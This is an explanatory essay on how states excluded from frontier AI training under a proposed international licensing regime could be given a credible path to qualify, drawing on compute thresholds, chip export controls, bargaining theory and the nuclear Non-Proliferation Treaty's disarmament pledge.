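# How states excluded from frontier AI development could be given a credible path to qualify

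## What an AI licensing regime would restrict, and whom it would exclude

An AI licensing regime would be an international arrangement under which only approved states, or developers in approved states, may train the most capable AI systems. No such regime exists as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted several versions. In the usual version, a few leading states that already host the most advanced development hold a licence from the start. The other states, called excluded states, agree not to train such systems in return for a promise that they can qualify later. An excluded state that applies for a licence, or prepares to, is called a late entrant. Nobody has yet made such a promise, so the evidence on whether a late entrant could rely on it comes from the drafts, national controls on chips and models, and older treaties, chiefly the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

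### Frontier training and the chips it needs

Training a model means using a computer to process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Frontier AI development means training at or near the highest capability yet reached, and so far that has taken ever larger runs. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The research group Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. When it made that estimate, the largest run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models may have passed that.

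Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that pace, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take the same sixteen chips a thousand years, and finishing it in three months would take about 64,000 chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of runs since 2018 to developers training for longer, but only more chips can close a gap this wide. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive known run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's.

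Very few companies can supply the hardware. Scher and colleagues report that in 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan made around 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips they contain. ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominated the special memory that AI chips use. Belfield compares the number of manufacturers with that in nuclear trade. Many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three, while each controlled dual-use nuclear product has between 6 and 59. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five governments could in principle decide who else trains frontier models. Stockpiling chips would help an excluded state only briefly, since each generation falls behind within a few years at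 most. However, China has a growing chip industry of its own, and the more chips it can produce and sell, the less the present suppliers can restrict access by agreement.

A compute threshold sets an amount of computation above which a training run needs permission or is forbidden. Governments would rather regulate what a model can do, but, as Belfield points out, they often learn that only after training, whereas a developer can estimate in advance how much computation a run will use.

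The compute threshold determines whom the regime excludes. In 2024 Belfield saw 10²⁶ FLOP emerging as the standard in domestic rules, a level that only a handful of companies could reach. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 10²⁴, a figure that *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had earlier given as an example. Grok 4 was trained with five hundred times that much compute. By the arithmetic above, about 130 H100s, costing about $4 million at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ in three months, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by the middle of that year. Most states could not afford to train at 10²⁶ anyway, but a threshold of 10²⁴ forbids training that universities and mid-sized companies in many countries could pay for.

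The compute threshold will also change over time. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now might match one of more than 10²⁶ today, so a regime meant to hold capability down must keep lowering its threshold. Belfield instead expects the threshold to rise with the frontier, so that it covers only the few largest systems. An excluded state that accepts a threshold today therefore knows little about what it will forbid by the time the state applies for a license.

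### Three kinds of access

A state may be denied the use of a finished model, access to chips, or permission to train its own frontier model. In disputes about "access to AI", people often treat these restrictions as one.

People can use a finished model over the internet, on its developer's servers, or run a copy on their own machines. Trager and colleagues stress that running a model takes far less computation than creating one. A state with modest data centres can therefore use the most advanced systems if someone gives it access.

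Developers can get access to chips by buying them or renting time on them. Some leading developers mainly rent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A large stock of chips does not amount to frontier development. Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the laboratories of Google and Meta for roughly another 15 per cent, which left more than half for other work.

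A licence would grant permission to train above the threshold, and the promise to excluded states concerns this permission. The other two kinds of access determine how useful it is. A licensed state without chips could not use its permission, and these regime designs do not guarantee that it would get them. Trager and colleagues note that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for exporting AI hardware to a state, because supplier governments weigh other things too. A late entrant could therefore meet every published condition and still have to wait for an export licence.

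Suppliers can also sell chips that cannot be used for frontier training. Belfield describes limits on how fast chips exchange data, which would stop buyers from linking them into the large clusters that such training needs. Buyers could still run models on them, which would be enough for many governments if they trusted that the supply of models would continue. Governments that lack this trust are likely to have the strongest wish for a national frontier model.

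### Certifying states, controlling chips, or banning everyone

Trager and colleagues were the first to propose in detail that a whole jurisdiction should qualify, rather than a company or project. Their model is civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a state that falls short. An International AI Organization would similarly check that a state had written international standards into its law and could enforce them. The state's own regulator would then license large models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use.

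Certified states could refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states. The organisation could even make both refusals a condition of certification. Punishing an outsider normally takes political effort, which governments tend to leave to each other, but under this clause they would punish by default and need to make an effort to be lenient. Certification would therefore matter more to an excluded state, because it would determine whether the state had access to every participating market or to none.

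Two features of the scheme favour the leading states. It covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict their military projects. Trager and colleagues also suggest reserving board seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, while still giving other states a say. Other states could gain seats as their industries advanced, but they will not advance far if they cannot buy chips.

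Belfield's design focuses more on hardware. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor developers and data centres, and spread the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The restriction need not be permanent. Belfield writes that the participating states "can reassess" if a state comes into compliance, but they would have no duty to do so.

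Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than a universal one. He concedes that critics may object to the chip agreement, as they do to the nuclear treaty, for unfairly dividing states into those that may possess a dangerous capability and those that may not. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. Belfield replies that the American controls of 2024 cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. That is a fair answer for China's situation in 2024, but the agreement would add a condition for states that can already buy the chips they want.

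Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, oppose licensing anyone. They believe that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would bar all parties, including the United States and China, from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. On paper, the treaty creates no licensed class for excluded states to qualify for.

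The treaty's institutions treat states less equally than its rule does. An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present in its data centre, and either could refuse. The technical body may also grant exemptions, which are effectively licences, for training runs above the ban threshold if it considers their purpose safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Either country can veto these exemptions too.

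Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. An amendment that the Council proposes takes effect once its members agree. The treaty presumes approval for chip sales between parties and denial for sales to outsiders, while sales of chipmaking equipment need the Council's consensus, even between parties. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that a small Council can change the rules quickly and that no agreement would work without these two states. They expect the Council to grow but leave its membership to negotiation, and the draft contains no criterion by which a state could claim a seat.

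The treaty also has no end date. All parties would meet every three years to review it, but only the Council could change it. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. The others may still act against it if it moves towards superintelligence, with force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions under which leaders might lift the ban, but leave the details open. The conditions are several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend; agreement among experts that the methods work; strong controls on misuse; and a globally monitored development project.

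The last of these conditions should matter most to excluded states. If one monitored project replaces the ban, a state's future access will depend on its place in that project, and the draft does not say who would have one. While the ban lasts, people could keep using existing models, so the countries that had trained the best ones would keep their lead. Even a ban that applies equally to all states would therefore require a promise to the excluded ones, though a different promise. They would have to believe that the ban will end, and that its end will not simply return control of frontier development to the two states that administered it.

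### Where things stand in December 2026

None of these designs has become law. American developers have made voluntary commitments to the US government, and the United States and other governments each set their own controls on chip exports. These arrangements restrict access to hardware, but they neither forbid a foreign state from training a frontier model nor give it a procedure for earning the right to do so.

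The closest thing to an international initiative is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched on 21 September 2026. Its first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, the president of the European Commission and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. Four days later 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

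The call asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks UN members only to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. An institution with those functions would not license developers. The signatories also want stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries "in access to the benefits of AI". Read strictly, that phrase covers the use of finished models and leaves open who may train them.

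The drafts give states some reasons to join that do not depend on later access. Trager and colleagues propose protection from other countries' unsafe systems, a share in safe technology, and trade. Scher and colleagues propose security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and economic sanctions on governments that still refuse to join. A small country that could never pay for a frontier training run may find these reasons sufficient. A country with the money, engineers and ambition to try would be giving up much more. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, after five years it will face runs about 3,000 times the size of those it gave up, and it will probably have to buy the chips from the same few suppliers. The drafts need to give such a country a reason to accept restraint now, while its refusal still matters, in exchange for access that others will decide on after it has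 fallen behind.

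## When a promise of future access is believable

Before joining a licensing regime, an excluded state has to judge whether the leading states will want to keep their promise of access when it falls due, and whether they could break it if they didn't.

A promise is credible if its maker will still have sufficient reason to keep it, or no choice but to keep it, when it falls due. A promise can fail this test even if the government making it is sincere, has written it into a treaty and has a reputation for keeping its word.

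### Sincerity, law and reputation

The officials who promise a licence may mean it, but other officials will later decide whether to grant it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a problem that would remain even if governments never changed. Two states can understand each other's motives perfectly and still be unable to trust each other, because one of them will later have a reason to break the bargain. Assurances of good intentions do little to solve this problem. Fearon's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which would have raised oil prices by reducing competition among sellers, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

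A treaty can make a promise legally binding without making it credible. No court or police force can make the United States or China admit a competitor to frontier AI development, the way a domestic court can order a ministry to issue a permit. A legal duty still helps, because a state that breaks a treaty gives others a grievance and often grounds for dropping their own obligations. A vague duty helps less, and vagueness is the usual complaint about the disarmament pledge in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

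Reputation gives a government a reason to keep promises that nobody can enforce. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that many agreements hold only because each side would lose later bargains by cheating, and those are worth more to it than the immediate gain. Reputation will not prevent cheating if the gain is large enough or if other states cannot see the breach. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had not settled the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had been rewarded, and Schelling thought the scheme implausible for that reason. Similarly, if a government promises to license a state "when it is ready", other states cannot check whether it has kept its word.

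*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states may have more confidence in a condition that has worked in earlier agreements. A state considering an AI regime would want examples of powerful states that admitted a rival on time, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a bargain but cannot reach it because one expects the other to break it later. The usual remedy is for the promiser to give up some freedom of action. In Schelling's illustration, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and does not believe the buyer's refusal to go higher. The refusal becomes believable if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, because any higher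 price would then bring the buyer's total above $21,000, which is more than the buyer is willing to pay.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Leading states would benefit in the same way, since an excluded state would give up more in return for a promise of future access if it had some way to hold them to it.

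Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the problem can arise even for a government with good and unchanging goals. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, so a government that always chose the best policy for the moment would refuse patents. Inventors would foresee this and invent less. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the start but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The practical answer is to set the length of patents in advance.

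An excluded state's past restraint is like a finished invention, in that withholding the promised reward can't undo it. Once the state has refrained from frontier AI development for ten years, the leading states already have what they bargained for. The state has little left to offer in exchange for the licence, though the leading states might still grant it to encourage others to stay in the regime.

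Discretion can also harm the government that keeps it. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, a government that sets policy anew in each period has higher inflation than one committed to stable prices, and no lower unemployment, because the public anticipates its choices. Leading states that judge every application as they see fit may likewise get less restraint from other states than if they made a firm commitment.

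Fearon's account adds a shift in power. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war while it was still weak. Fearon argues that such a promise was so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to ask for more. In his model, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects a later attack.

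Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift must be. In a simple case, two states divide a territory, and a war would destroy a fraction d of its value. One state's chance of winning will soon rise by D. If both care enough about the future, the other state prefers to fight at once when

D × (1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting before the shift, and the right side is what the war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the bargain fails once the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. If the shift is smaller, the two states can still find terms that both prefer to war.

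These are models of war between two states, whereas a licensing regime would involve many states and need not lead to war. The comparison holds if "fight" becomes "refuse to join and build frontier models anyway". An excluded state has the most influence during the negotiations, when its refusal could spoil the agreement, and it loses influence every year that the leading states train frontier models and it does not. In Fearon's preventive-war model, power shifts for outside reasons such as economic growth, but here the agreement itself would cause part of the shift.

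### What the excluded state needs to believe

A simple model shows how much confidence an excluded state would need. It waits for a licence, instead of going its own way, if

p × δ^T × V + B ≥ U.

An excluded state would be persuaded to wait for access if the chance p that the leading states keep their promise is at least (U − B) / (δ^T × V). U is the value to the state of going its own way, and B is the present value of the benefits it receives while it waits, such as cheap use of finished models. V is the value of access when it comes, and T is the number of years of waiting. The discount factor δ measures how much the state cares about the future. At 0.93, a benefit next year counts for 93 per cent of the same benefit now, and a benefit in ten years for about 48 per cent.

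The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for a real state. All cases use δ = 0.93 and U = 30.

| Case | T (years) | V | B | Smallest sufficient p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Shorter wait | 5 | 100 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Larger interim benefits | 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.21 |
| Late access worth less | 10 | 40 | 10 | above 1 |

In the starting case, a state will wait even if it thinks the leading states will probably break their promise, because access is worth more than three times as much as going its own way. Halving the wait or doubling the interim benefits makes the state even easier to persuade.

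If late access is worth only 40, no promise is enough. Even guaranteed access in ten years would be worth about 19 today, and the interim benefits would bring the total to 29, just short of 30. Access could lose this much value if the frontier advances during the wait. The late entrant would start with less experience and fewer engineers, and foreign companies would already be serving its potential customers. It might also have to buy far more chips than it would have needed at the start.

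Delay therefore weakens the promise both because the state discounts later benefits and because the benefits themselves shrink. Suppose the value of access falls by a constant percentage each year, from 100 to 40 over ten years. After five years it would be about 63, and the state would need a p of about 0.45. Cutting the wait from ten years to five would turn an impossible bargain into one that requires only slightly more confidence than the starting case.

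The model also assumes that a state gets nothing more if the leading states break their promise. But a state that had kept its engineers and some of its chips could restart its own programme. If that fallback were worth 20 after ten years, the p needed in the starting case would fall from 0.41 to about 0.27. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would remove most of this fallback, because a party must give up or disable its large chip clusters before withdrawing. The rule has a safety purpose, but it makes joining riskier.

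Leading states can also persuade others to join by making refusal worse. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only parties to the agreement could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. This restriction lowers U in the model, and a fall from 30 to 20 has the same effect on the required p as doubling the interim benefits. Lowering U does not make the leading states more likely to keep their promise. A state that joins for this reason has been coerced, and it may leave or cheat if it finds another supplier of chips.

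### What the leading state gains by breaking the promise

The leading state will keep its promise on the due date only if it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by continuing to exclude the other state. The excluded state's p is its estimate, years in advance, of the chance that this condition will hold.

Promises are harder to keep than threats in one respect. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat burdens its maker when it fails to influence the other side, while a promise does so when it succeeds. A leading state that threatens sanctions does not have to impose them if everyone complies, but one that promises a licence in return for compliance must then accept a new competitor.

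Leading states may want to keep excluding even their friends, because exclusion can bring profits, military advantage and influence over states that depend on foreign models. Belfield notes that the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the atomic bomb after the Second World War, although both had been its partners in the wartime project.

A leading state could gain a great deal by excluding others if AI gives its owner a lasting advantage. It might use advanced systems to improve its next systems faster than anyone could catch up, or to make its rivals' weapons useless. Reputation would then be a weak restraint, because the state would have little to fear from others' distrust. Fearon compares such cases to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot restrain them, because the victim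 of a single betrayal cannot retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state came close to building it.

The regime itself could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models lead those of China, the next closest state, by about seven months. Competitors can close a gap of that size. If the regime stops them from training for ten years while the leader continues, the leader will have far more to lose by admitting them then than it had at the start.

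Falling compute requirements could reverse this. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after ten years a model as capable as Grok 4 would take less than 10²² FLOP to train, which sixteen H100 chips could do in about six days. The leading states would gain little by withholding permission for training that needs so little compute, and they would find a ban hard to enforce, so they might well keep their promise.

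This objection is valid but incomplete, because the developments that make exclusion less valuable to the leading states may also make access less valuable to a late entrant. Suppose that access in ten years will be worth either 160 or 40, with equal chances, so that the average is still 100. The leading states will grant it only if it turns out to be worth 40. The chance of admission is then one half, which is above the 0.41 required in the starting case. But the excluded state's expected gain is only half of 40, or 20, which is worth about 10 today. Adding its interim benefits of 10 gives 20, well below the 30 it could have by going its own way. An excluded state should therefore ask how likely the leading states are to keep the promise if access proves valuable.

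### The late entrant's own promise

The leading states have a similar worry about the late entrant. To get its licence, the late entrant must promise to test its models, admit inspectors and prevent dangerous uses. It has a strong reason to keep these promises while its application is pending. Once it has trained a frontier model, it may decide that the safety rules only slow it down. The other states could then cancel its licence, but it would still know how to build such models.

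Fearon describes the same difficulty in bargaining over strategic territory, where a concession strengthens the recipient. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because its leaders believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had clearly wished to avoid. A licence also strengthens its recipient, so a leading state may refuse an applicant that sincerely intends to follow the rules.

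This worry lowers p, and it also gives a leading state an excuse to break its promise. A government that simply wants to keep its lead can say that it doubts the applicant's future conduct. Other states may be unable to tell whether it is being careful or breaking its promise, so its reputation will suffer less. An applicant that can bind itself to the safety rules would remove both the worry and the excuse, so it has a reason to accept strict inspection.

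Dividing the licence into stages would help both sides. In one of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one small payment at a time. A regime could likewise raise a late entrant's training limit each year, so long as the entrant passed inspections and the leading states kept supplying chips. Powell's analysis supports this approach. In his model, states can keep bargaining when each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, whereas a single large shift can lead to war.

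Granting access in stages will not work if one stage matters far more than the others. If models above a certain size gave their owners a decisive military capability, the leading states would have as much reason to refuse that stage as to refuse the whole licence. A state that reaches the last stage also has less reason to behave well, because no further access depends on it. The leading states could keep some control by remaining the only suppliers of replacement chips. That would protect them from a late entrant that abandoned its safety rules, but it would also let them cut off an entrant that had followed the rules.

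### Four ways to improve the bargain

According to the model, four changes would make an excluded state more willing to wait. A shorter wait and larger interim benefits would reduce how confident it needs to be in the promise. It would have reason to be more confident if the leading states ensured that they would lose more by breaking the promise, or handed the decision to someone else.

A shorter wait gives the applicant access while it is still valuable. It also gives the leading states less time to extend their lead, so they have less to gain from refusing access. But the wait must be long enough for inspectors to learn whether the applicant's safety controls work. Staged access eases this conflict by letting the applicant begin training larger models before it has passed every test.

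**Larger interim benefits** make a broken promise less damaging. If B is 30 in the model, the state would join even without a promised licence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes sharing AI resources and technology as an incentive for states not at the forefront. Citing work by Claire Dennis and others, it adds that leading states might also favour sharing as a way to increase their share of the world market. Such benefits are easier to believe in because the supplier gains from providing them.

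However, benefits that arrive year by year depend on a promise to keep providing them. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls costs that fall due later "installment costs" and notes that a state which can stop bearing them faces a new commitment problem. A data centre that the excluded state owns and can run without foreign help is therefore worth more to it than an equally generous subscription to a foreign model. But the more it can do with that data centre, the more the leading states will worry about what it trains there.

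**A larger penalty for breaking the promise** changes what the leading state chooses when the promise comes due. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show they are serious. They can sink costs, by spending money or effort at the start that they will not recover, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, for instance because voters would punish them. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

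The distinction matters because money already spent does not affect a later decision. A leading state that paid for an expensive licensing agency would show that it cared about the regime at the time, but it could still refuse the first applicant. A penalty for refusal would remain in force when that decision came. Quek also describes "reducible costs", which a state pays at the start and can recover by keeping its word. One example would be a deposit that the leading states get back when they grant the licence. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other kinds of cost did so only when they were high. The experiments measured how credible people found a signal, which is weaker evidence about what a government would do with a frontier technology at stake.

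Leading states can also reduce what they would gain by refusing access. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit some of its new strength to make its rivals less afraid of the future. In an AI regime, the leading states could slow their own training while others wait to qualify.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) examines the main crises of the Cold War and doubts that states tie their hands at all, arguing that governments prefer flexible commitments because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. Leading states may similarly fear having to license a government that has become hostile or careless since they made the promise. They are more likely to accept a penalty for refusing a licence if its conditions already exclude such governments, so making the late entrant's promise more credible would make it easier for leading states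 to make theirs credible.

**Taking the decision away from the promiser** makes a promise more believable still. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, which protect staff from threats because the staff cannot open the vault early. A regime could similarly grant a licence automatically on a fixed date, or leave the decision to an independent body. Schelling also saw that such arrangements can fail. In his example, a house buyer makes a bet with a third person to back up his refusal to pay more than $16,000, but the seller could pay that person a modest sum to release him. Leading states could likewise escape their promise if they fund the licensing body or can replace its members.

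## The nuclear treaty's disarmament pledge as a precedent

Governments have struck a bargain of this kind before. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, five states may possess nuclear weapons and the other members, now 186, may not. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. None of them has disarmed, so an excluded state deciding whether to trust a promise from leading states will probably look at this one first. But the promise was vaguer than many accounts suggest, and it did not concern admission to the group of five.

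### The terms of the bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets precise duties for states without nuclear weapons. Under Article II, they may not make or acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they divert no nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Article III also gave states that joined at the start 180 days to begin negotiating their inspection agreements, which then had to take effect within eighteen months.

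Article IV gives members benefits in the meantime. Every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it.

Article VI contains the disarmament pledge. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on stopping the nuclear arms race "at an early date", eliminating nuclear weapons, and agreeing on general disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to the arms race. The duty to negotiate applies to every member, including those without nuclear weapons.

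Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France qualified easily, and China, which first tested in October 1964, qualified by a little over two years. India first tested in 1974, so it can join only as a state without nuclear weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block another state from qualifying.

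### Why the pledge has no date, measure or judge

The negotiators left these things out knowingly. In *Disarmament as Politics*, Harries (2015) traces the decision through the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which negotiated the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the committee in August 1967, after long private talks with each other and their allies. The drafts had no disarmament article and declared an intention to disarm only in the preamble. Canada had suggested this approach, according to *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007). Christopher Ford was the American special representative for nuclear non-proliferation when he wrote this paper, largely to defend his country's record.

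India and Sweden, among others, wanted a package deal in which other states would give up the bomb if the nuclear powers agreed to specific steps, such as a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of material for weapons, and cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that insisting on these steps would make a treaty impossible. Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador, accepted their argument and proposed in September 1967 that the parties should "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of specific goals. He called this an "imperfect obligation". The superpowers' next draft, in January 1968, used his phrase about negotiating in good faith but omitted the list of goals.

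A deadline would have raised a similar difficulty. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, had pressed hard for disarmament, but Sweden conceded late in the talks that states could hardly take on a legal duty to reach agreements. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said that Article VI required no particular agreement because nobody could predict what the negotiations would produce.

The non-nuclear states got a conference instead of a judge. Members would meet after five years to review how the treaty was working, and a later amendment to the draft allowed for further meetings every five years. British diplomats told West Germany that the reviews would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried to make a lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving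 the treaty, but failed. The conferences work by consensus, so each nuclear power can block a finding against itself, and a dissatisfied state can do little except block the final document.

The non-nuclear states did win one source of influence, a later vote on how long the treaty would last. Several of them, including West Germany and Italy, objected to a permanent treaty, which the Italian ambassador compared to an "iron corset". The treaty would therefore run for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period.

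### The pledge since 1995

In May 1995, members extended the treaty indefinitely. In exchange, the nuclear powers accepted a set of disarmament goals, a stronger review process, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Harries considers the extension good for security, because each state could now rely on its neighbours' restraint to last. But he also thinks it turned an uneasy compromise into the basis of a permanent regime. In return for more promises, the non-nuclear states had given up the one decision that needed their votes, and they have had nothing comparable to withhold since.

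The promises became more detailed. In 2000, the review conference agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010, it adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. The more specific commitments had mixed results.

| Commitment | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | 1995 | Completed on time, but still not in force |
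| Negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons | 1995, 2000 | Negotiations have not begun |
| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995 | No such zone exists |
| Bring the START II arms treaty into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |
| Report on disarmament steps by 2014 | 2010 | The five reported, but no new negotiations followed |

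The two commitments that the nuclear powers met had a date and a result that anyone could check. A date was not enough when the outcome also depended on national parliaments. The test ban cannot take effect until nine more states, including the United States, Russia and China, ratify it (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*).

No review conference since 2010 has agreed on a final document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each of the last three failures to a different regional dispute. In 2015 members could not agree on the Middle East zone, in 2022 Russia rejected language about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied, and in 2026 the dispute was about Iran. According to Kimball, the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons and would not accept criticism of American and Israeli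 attacks on Iranian facilities under IAEA inspection.

A compromise on Iran would have done little for disarmament. Kimball reports that the five nuclear powers had already forced the removal of every passage committing them to begin negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". BASIC, a British think tank, reports in *A Broken Bargain?* that the conference president produced four drafts before the meeting closed without agreement on 22 May. In November, Khotcholava (2026) still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

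New START, the last agreed limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals, capped American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired on 5 February 2026, before the conference met. The two countries now have no agreed limits on these weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but BASIC reports that the United States had not reciprocated.

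Even so, the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it once had. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, up from roughly 38,000 when the treaty took effect. *More coordinated efforts needed to reduce nuclear weapons* (Hanson, 2026) puts the present number at around 12,400, more than 80 per cent below the peak. The total may soon rise. Hanson notes that China is expanding its arsenal rapidly and that France and Britain have announced increases.

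### The pledge in court

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has twice dealt with the duty to disarm. It first did so in a 1996 advisory opinion, after the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges went beyond that question and declared unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. William Boothby, a former British military lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* (2026) that this strengthened Article VI, although some may find a duty to achieve a negotiated outcome problematic.

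Ford disputes the Court's reading of Article VI. He points out that advisory opinions do not bind states and that nobody had asked the Court to interpret the article. He also thinks the reading makes little sense as a duty on a single state, because an agreement needs at least two. A government could negotiate in good faith with a partner that refused every offer and still break the rule as the Court stated it.

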